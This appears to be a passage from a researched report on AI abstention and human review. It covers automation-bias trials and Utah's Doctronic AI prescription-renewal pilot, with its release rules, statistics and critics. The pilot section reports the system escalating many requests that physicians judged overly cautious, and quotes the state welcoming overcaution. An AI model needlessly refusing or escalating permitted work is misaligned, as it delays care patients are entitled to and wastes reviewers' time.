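Previous experience with decision-support tools may matter. Missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used one in practice and by only 2 points among those who had. This comparison was exploratory, and the experienced group was also older and included more physicians.

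The experiment measured clinicians' reactions to an abstention notice, not the benefit of a working threshold. The clinicians answered an online survey, with no patient at risk. The researchers used the known diagnoses to choose which predictions to withhold, so only about 11% of the withheld predictions were correct. A real threshold has to rely on confidence scores, so it withholds many correct predictions and would deprive clinicians of useful advice.

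### What to tell the reviewer

In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) tested what people should be told when a model abstains. They asked 198 online participants whether photographs from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti contained an animal. A model had abstained on all 80 photographs, and the researchers chose them so that the prediction it would have made was right for half. Each participant saw 20 photographs with no message, 20 with a notice that the model had deferred, 20 with the model's prediction and 20 with both.

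Participants were right 58.4% of the time with no message and 61.9% with the notice alone. Bondi and colleagues suggest that the notice made people concentrate harder. Showing the prediction lowered accuracy from 60.2% to 57.8%, averaged over photographs with and without the notice. People and the model tended to make mistakes on the same photographs. Most people already agreed with the model when it was right, so seeing its prediction helped little. More people disagreed at first when the model was wrong, and the prediction could mislead them.

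The abstention notice helped people with the Serengeti photographs but came with more missed treatments in the hospital cases. This could be because participants looking at photographs had one question to answer, while the clinicians had three and saw predictions for some of them. An operator whose system answers only part of a case should therefore check whether reviewers neglect the rest.

When a system withholds its answer, showing reviewers the evidence it gathered may still help them. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues describe a model they built at Google DeepMind to check facts in sentences written by Gemini. They sent the sentences the model was unsure about to online workers. Without help, individual workers judged 69.3% of these sentences correctly. Workers who saw the model's search results and the passages it had selected, but not its verdict,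 reached 73.3%. Workers who also saw the model's reasoning and verdict did better where the model was right and worse where it was wrong, with no significant gain overall.

In a later round, with more practised workers, the evidence no longer improved accuracy, and the full display with verdict and confidence reduced it. A display that helps at first therefore needs to be tested again as reviewers improve.

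Reviewers also need to be able to abstain, for example by passing a case to a specialist. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports an experiment with 863 people in which having AI advice available reduced how often they withheld judgement by about 30 percentage points. Accuracy fell by 17 points, or by 11 when there was something at stake. This is another reason to hide a doubtful answer from the person reviewing it.

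### How much harm wrong advice does

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation and disregard information that contradicts it. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) sets out the plan for a randomised trial of this bias in Pakistan, and *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* gives the results. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

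The physicians with flawed recommendations scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the whole loss came from the three altered cases, scores on those cases fell by an average of about 28 points. Consulting the model was optional, and about 70% of the participants did so, according to NEJM Clinician. The comparison group had error-free advice, so the trial measured how much the errors lowered scores but did not test whether flawed advice is worse than none.

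Experience only partly protects people from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% and 19.8% correctly. A strict abstention threshold could build similar trust, because nearly every answer the system gives would be right, and people might then overlook the few remaining errors. The study did not test this, because it had no group that started without the ten correct suggestions.

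Trials with planted errors show how people react to a mistake, but not how often they would encounter one. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which pathologists had help from an AI model that made its own errors. Accuracy fell after AI assistance in only 0.6% of observations, and improved more often.

Advice can raise people's average accuracy and still mislead them when it is wrong. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), a language model's help raised the accuracy of 46 physicians from 70.8% to 82.6%. Citations that appeared to support the model's answer made physicians more willing to follow it, whether it was right or wrong. With such citations, they adopted correct advice in 77% of the relevant cases, up from 34%, but resisted wrong advice in only 35%, down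 from 92%. In the fact-checking experiment, evidence shown without a verdict had helped workers without misleading them in this way.

### Showing reliability by category

An operator who has measured the model's accuracy in each category could show it to reviewers to help them judge when to trust the model. *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) tested a similar idea with 272 members of the public, who guessed whether people in a Californian survey earned more than $80,000. The model was right 80% of the time. To find out where it made mistakes, the researchers trained a decision tree that sorted the surveyed people into groups by characteristics such as age and education. They then showed some participants the model's accuracy for the group each surveyed person belonged to.

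| Information shown | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| Prediction only | 79.0% |
| Prediction, with overall accuracy stated at the start | 79.6% |
| Prediction and the model's confidence in it | 82.5% |
| Prediction, overall accuracy and accuracy on similar people | 81.5% |

Only the last two groups did significantly better than participants without AI. Participants could not use overall accuracy to tell a good prediction from a bad one. They could use accuracy on similar people to do this, but it was no better than an ordinary confidence score.

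The local figure also misled people when it was too high. For half of the model's mistakes, the researchers deliberately chose cases where accuracy on similar people was above 80%. Participants who saw the local figure had 1.9 times the odds of following these mistakes compared with those who saw only the prediction. For the other mistakes, where the figure was suitably low, their odds were about 45% lower. *Beyond Confidence Scores* (2026), a later article for physicians about the same experiment, describes the local figure as especially valuable when the AI was wrong but confident, but the original results contradict this. In those cases, showing only the prediction was safer than adding either the local figure or a confidence score. The confidence score raised the odds of following a mistake 2.8 times, more than the local figure did, but the difference between the two was not significant.

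Physicians may benefit from similar information. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians worked with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, half of which were deliberately wrong. Physicians who also saw the model's benchmark accuracy and a traffic-light rating for each case scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who did not. The rating came from three other language models, not from past cases. The trial did not test the two cues separately.

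*Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024) found that telling people how well calibrated an AI was helped them notice bad calibration. But they then relied on the AI too little, and their decisions did not improve.

If a reviewer sees a withheld answer, the accuracy figure beside it should be for withheld answers in that category, measured on enough cases to be reliable. In category A of the earlier two-category example, the model was right on 92% of all questions but on only 80% of those it withheld under the separate 5% limits, so a reviewer who saw 92% would trust the withheld answers too much. The Serengeti results support hiding the model's answer from the reviewer, in which case no accuracy figure is needed.

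### A harder mix of cases

Abstention leaves reviewers with harder cases, even if they aren't told that the system abstained. In a study of 1,918 sentences by Jain and colleagues, people's majority vote was correct on 80.6% of all the sentences, but on only 71.3% of the 280 that the model was unsure about. People still did better than the model, which got 60.5% of those 280 right.

A forecast that ignores the harder mix will be too optimistic. The model was right on about 92.4% of the other 1,638 sentences. With h at 80.6%, the formula predicts a combined accuracy of 90.6%, but the actual figure was 89.3%. The model alone reached 87.7%, so the forecast would overstate the gain from human review by about 80%.

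Hard cases also take people longer. Bondi and colleagues estimate that a person needs 5 to 10 seconds for a difficult photograph and one second for an easy one. Their system would send people about 1,000 of 109,000 photographs a month, which cuts the number they review by 99%. If those 1,000 take ten seconds each and the rest take one, review time would fall by about 91%, from about 33 hours to 3. Their comparison figure of 302 hours is consistent with ten seconds for every photograph, including the easy ones.

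Abstention can also change the share of positive cases. About three in ten of the original photographs contained an animal, compared with 46% of the 1,297 on which the model abstained. Suppose a reviewer spots 80% of animals and wrongly reports an animal in 20% of empty photographs. With the same skill, the reviewer's reports of an animal would be right 63% of the time across the original photographs and 78% of the time across those on which the model abstained.

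People may also judge differently when the mix of cases changes. Laboratory studies of visual search have long found that people miss more targets when targets are rare. A queue with more positive cases might therefore lead to fewer misses and more false alarms, but Bondi and colleagues did not test this. By contrast, perhaps one released answer in 30 contains an error, so staff who audit these answers may come to expect none.

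### Fatigue and lost practice

A day spent only on difficult cases could tire reviewers and make them less accurate, but none of these experiments followed people through such a day. The nearest evidence is from the respiratory study, in which clinicians rated the difficulty of cases on a four-point scale. The average rating rose slightly, from 1.17 without AI to 1.27 when the model withheld a prediction.

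Abstention might also make work less tiring by sparing people advice they would have to weigh against their own judgement. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, gave 455 people eight financial decisions. For one group, the AI abstained on two of the middle four. For the other, it recommended an equally good alternative on two of them, even to people who had already chosen well. Everyone then received advice on the last two decisions.

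Among the 115 people who rated their own financial skills highest, abstention raised acceptance of the later advice from 38.2% to 53.3%. Among the rest, acceptance fell from 73.4% to 68.1%, but the change was not significant. Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the increase to a lighter mental burden. Abstention may also have helped by sparing confident people two suggestions to change a good choice. All the advice in the experiment was correct and the session lasted about 15 minutes, so it provides little evidence of how reviewers would respond over a working week.

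The harm to training is also mostly feared rather than shown. The concern is that trainees learn what is normal from routine cases, and a system that handles those leaves them mainly the exceptions. The fact-checking workers improved from 75.1% to 82.7%, even though the rounds between those two measurements used only sentences on which the model had low or moderate confidence. But checking a sentence online is far easier to learn than medicine, and the researchers did not compare practice on hard cases with practice on a normal mix.

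The random audits that an operator already needs could give trainees some routine work. If a trainee decides each audited case before seeing the system's answer, the audit also shows how accurate people are on ordinary cases and whether that accuracy is falling.

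## A worked case of release by category: prescription renewals in Utah

Since about the start of 2026, Utah residents have been able to renew prescriptions through an AI system from the company Doctronic. For now, a physician approves every renewal before it reaches a pharmacy. The state plans to lift this advance review for one group of drugs at a time, once pharmacies have filled 250 prescriptions in the group. The pilot therefore tests release by category on real patients, although the state only decides whether to release each group and does not set a required confidence score for it.

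The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), signed in October 2025 despite its title, sets the terms. The system may renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but may not start a drug or change a dose. The patient proves their identity and photographs the label or bottle. The system checks the prescription against Surescripts, a national prescription database, and asks the patient about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness and laboratory tests. If the answers fit clinical guidelines, it recommends renewal. It sends the request to a physician if the database shows a newer dose, the information conflicts or the case looks too complex. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a physician.

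The agreement lists 192 drugs. The list leaves out controlled substances, injections, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026). The exclusion for laboratory monitoring is not absolute, since the list includes the diabetes drug metformin, for which the memorandum describes kidney tests as relevant.

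### The rule for releasing a group

Under the original agreement, physicians would review renewals for the first 250 patients before the pharmacy received them. For the next 1,000 patients, the system would send renewals directly to the pharmacy, and physicians would review all of them afterwards. After that, physicians would check 5% to 10% of renewals each month. The patient counts covered all drugs together, so 250 patients taking statins and blood-pressure tablets could have ended advance review for blood thinners too.

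*AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* (Becker's Hospital Review, January 2026) described a different rule, under which physicians would review the first 250 prescriptions in each drug class. The state later amended the agreement along these lines. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each "medication group" now advances separately, and only after 250 filled prescriptions and the office's approval.

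The FAQ gives no definition of a medication group. The likeliest one is the "class" column in the agreement's drug list, which has nine values:

| Class | Drugs on the original list |
|---|---|
| Inflammation and pain | 50 |
| Cardiovascular | 42 |
| Digestion and nutrition | 32 |
| Mental and brain health | 21 |
| Women's health | 15 |
| Metabolic | 12 |
| Eyes | 8 |
| Men's health | 7 |
| Blood thinners and antiplatelet drugs | 5 |

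The agreement also sets no minimum for the three measures it names for the first phase: the share of requests the system approves, how often physicians agree with it, and how often the renewal reaches the pharmacy. For newer pilots in which an AI can start a treatment, the FAQ does give a standard of at least 95% agreement with physicians and no missed "hard stops", the rules that must block a prescription.

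No group appears to have been released yet. In July 2026, physicians were still reviewing every refill and the company expected full automation soon, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). In October, physicians still had to approve every recommendation, according to Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026). The agreement's first term ended that month, and any extension needed a decision by the office. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) reported in November that the state had kept the programme but dropped butalbital, a sedative in a headache remedy, and flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug.

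### Results from the first five months

The state's data sheet gives only percentages for each decision, which TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reproduces. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. Physicians agreed with 91% of the recommendations and 69% of the escalations. For every 1,000 requests, that works out as follows:

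| System's decision | Physician's view | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended renewal | Agreed | 655 |
| Recommended renewal | Wanted more information | 65 |
| Escalated | Agreed | 193 |
| Escalated | Overly cautious | 87 |

About 6.5% of all requests were recommendations that the physician was not ready to approve, and 8.7% were unnecessary escalations. Coverage was 72%, and selective risk was 9% if every request for more information counts as an error.

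That is probably too harsh, since a physician who asks for a laboratory result may still renew the drug. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, nobody had reported a serious safety incident to the state about three months into the pilot, and Doctronic had rated the disagreements as ranging from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk". The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, adds that reviewers agreed with the system as often as they agreed with each other. If so, 91% may be close to the highest score any system could get from these reviewers.

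But agreement is a weak measure of correctness here. The physicians judged each case on the information the AI had gathered, so if a patient forgot to mention a new diagnosis, the AI and the physician could make the same mistake. The physicians had also seen the AI's recommendation, so automation bias may have raised the agreement rate. They also worked for Doctronic. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes the sample as small and reports that the state has begun an independent review.

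In its proposal to the state, Doctronic cited an earlier study of 500 urgent-care visits in which its treatment plans matched clinicians' plans 99.2% of the time. Urgent care mostly concerns new complaints, so the study provides little evidence about whether a long-term drug is still suitable.

### What 250 reviews can show

Suppose the office released a group only after physicians had reviewed 250 recommendations and found no errors. By the exact binomial bound, the office could then state with 95% confidence that the group's error rate was at most

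$$1-0.05^{1/250}\approx 1.2\%.$$

A class with a true error rate of 1% would pass this test with probability $0.99^{250}$, or about 8%. If all nine classes had that error rate, the chance that at least one passed would be 53%. A joint 95% guarantee across all nine classes raises the bound on each class's error rate from 1.2% to 2.1%.

In practice, a rule that allows no disagreements would block every group. At the 9% disagreement rate of the first five months, the chance of 250 agreements in a row is less than one in a billion. The office therefore has to allow some disagreements or count only serious ones, and the second option requires someone to decide which are serious.

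The 95% agreement standard from the newer pilots would allow 12 disagreements in 250 reviews. A group would pass about 1% of the time if its true disagreement rate were 9%, but about a quarter of the time if it were 6%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than 5%, the office could accept at most six disagreements. It would also have to set the number of reviews in advance, because repeated checks give a group extra chances to pass by luck.

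The amended rule counts filled prescriptions, but a recommendation that a physician turns down may never be filled. The agreement rate must include these recommendations in its denominator, or it will be too high.

### Rare harms and uneven groups

Even a perfect record over 250 renewals is weak evidence that severe harm is rare. If one renewal in 1,000 seriously hurt a patient, 250 renewals would include no such case 78% of the time. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 1,000 takes 2,995 renewals without a case, more than all nine classes would supply at 250 each. Harm may also appear weeks after the physician reviews the request, as with internal bleeding on a blood thinner, so detecting it requires following up with patients.

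A dangerous drug can also go unnoticed in a large class. Flecainide was one of 42 cardiovascular drugs. If it made up one in 200 of the class's renewals, physicians would see about one flecainide request among the 250, and whether the class passed would depend mostly on its blood-pressure tablets and statins. The inflammation and pain class includes steroid tablets as well as cough remedies and antihistamines.

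The state has dealt with this partly by writing rules for individual drugs. After members of the medical and pharmacy boards raised concerns, the memorandum of May 2026 proposed removing flecainide. For the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban and the antiplatelet drug clopidogrel, it proposed asking patients about bleeding, recent procedures and interacting drugs before each refill, and referring any "yes" to a physician. Patients on these drugs would also need current laboratory results and a physician visit at about 90 days, then reviews twice a year. These rules protect patients better than the 250-case count because they don't depend on a rare problem turning up in the sample.

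Small groups, by contrast, can take too long to reach 250 renewals. Suppose pharmacies fill 400 of the system's renewals a month. A group with a quarter of them reaches 250 in two and a half months, while a group with 2% takes 31 months, far longer than the pilot's first term. Merging small groups would speed this up, but putting blood thinners in with eye drops would defeat the purpose of having groups.

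### Physicians' time during and after full review

The published figures do not include review times, so any estimate of the workload needs assumptions. If checking a recommendation takes four minutes and handling an escalated request takes ten, each 1,000 requests require about 95 hours of physicians' time in the first phase. The second phase requires just as much of their time because they still review every renewal, and the only difference is that patients get their drugs sooner.

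In the third phase, physicians would handle the 280 escalated requests and check 36 to 72 of the 720 renewals, which would take 49 to 51 hours. Full release would therefore save almost half of the time. If the qualifying groups made up only half of the requests, the saving would be a little under a quarter.

Unneeded escalations account for 14.5 of the remaining hours, so making the system less cautious would save the most additional time. But the office wrote in its data sheet that for a new system "overcaution is appropriate and welcome". If the results stayed the same, in about 65 of every 1,000 requests the system would renew a prescription that a physician would have held back for more information. A random check of 5% to 10% would find three to seven of these, after the patients had received the drug.

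### The request to suspend the pilot

On 20 April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. Its members had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. They argued that every refill requires a new clinical judgement about dose, side effects, interactions and whether the drug still works, and that patients who renew without one can stay on outdated treatment for years.

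The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) states that a physician was reviewing every renewal, medical professionals had vetted the plan before launch, and the state could change or cancel the pilot at any time. Officials also invited the board to examine the agreement and escalation rates. The reply answers the worry about immediate danger, but the board's main objection applies to the later phases, when physicians will no longer review every renewal.

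Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, criticised the pilot in a commentary summarised in Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). Mello found little evidence of how the system performed before launch, no plan for an independent evaluation or for publishing results, and terms of service that disclaimed liability. The state has since published results, begun an independent evaluation and proposed removing the company's malpractice waiver. It is still unclear whether the company would be responsible for a mistake as a prescribing doctor is. Mello told Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that courts have not settled the question, mostly because nobody has brought it before them.

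Mello also pointed out that physicians use expiring prescriptions to bring patients in for other care. In Straight Arrow News' *Paging Dr. Algorithm*, Daniel Aaron, a physician and legal scholar at the University of Utah, gave the example of a patient who comes for a renewal and mentions a headache or a rash, so that a clinician can work out whether the drug is the cause. Reviews of renewal decisions can't measure the loss of what these visits catch, since a correct renewal can still replace a visit that would have found another problem.

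Some critics would accept autonomous renewals on stricter terms. Eric Bressman of the University of Pennsylvania wants AI prescribers to meet standards like those for human doctors. The American College of Physicians urged the board to oppose autonomous renewals until independently validated evidence shows they are safe and effective.

### The case for the pilot

The state's argument starts with the harm of leaving prescriptions unrenewed. The memorandum cites estimates that about 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, and that failure to take prescribed medicine is associated with about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States. A new patient in Utah may wait weeks or months for an appointment, while the system can handle a request in minutes. Under Chow's rule, answers can be released at lower confidence when withholding them would do serious harm. For someone about to run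 out of blood-pressure tablets, an unnecessary escalation could be harmful if the physician is slow to respond.

The memorandum also compares the system with current renewal practice rather than an ideal consultation. Clinicians often approve renewals from a queue with little individual review. Telehealth services renew drugs for patients whose earlier records they can't see. Utah already lets pharmacists dispense an emergency refill of a non-controlled drug, for 30 days or the last quantity dispensed, without the prescriber's approval. Requiring Doctronic to obtain full medical records would hold it to a standard that these routes don't meet, and would exclude some of the people with the worst access to care. The office recommended that the company encourage patients to share their records or take a free video appointment, and document the reasons patients give for declining.

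This comparison is fair up to a point, but the office concedes its main weakness, which is that the AI has only a text conversation and a record of past prescriptions, while an emergency doctor can examine the patient and a local pharmacist may know them. Missing information also matters most in long-term illness, because the right dose can change as a patient's kidney function or blood pressure changes.

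No one yet knows whether the benefits outweigh these risks. Three months in, the office had only anecdotes about benefits, such as help in several languages and at any hour, because it had scheduled most outcome measures for later phases. People who choose to use the system may also differ from those who don't. To find out whether the system prevents missed doses without causing more harm, the state would have to compare its users with similar patients who renew in the usual way.
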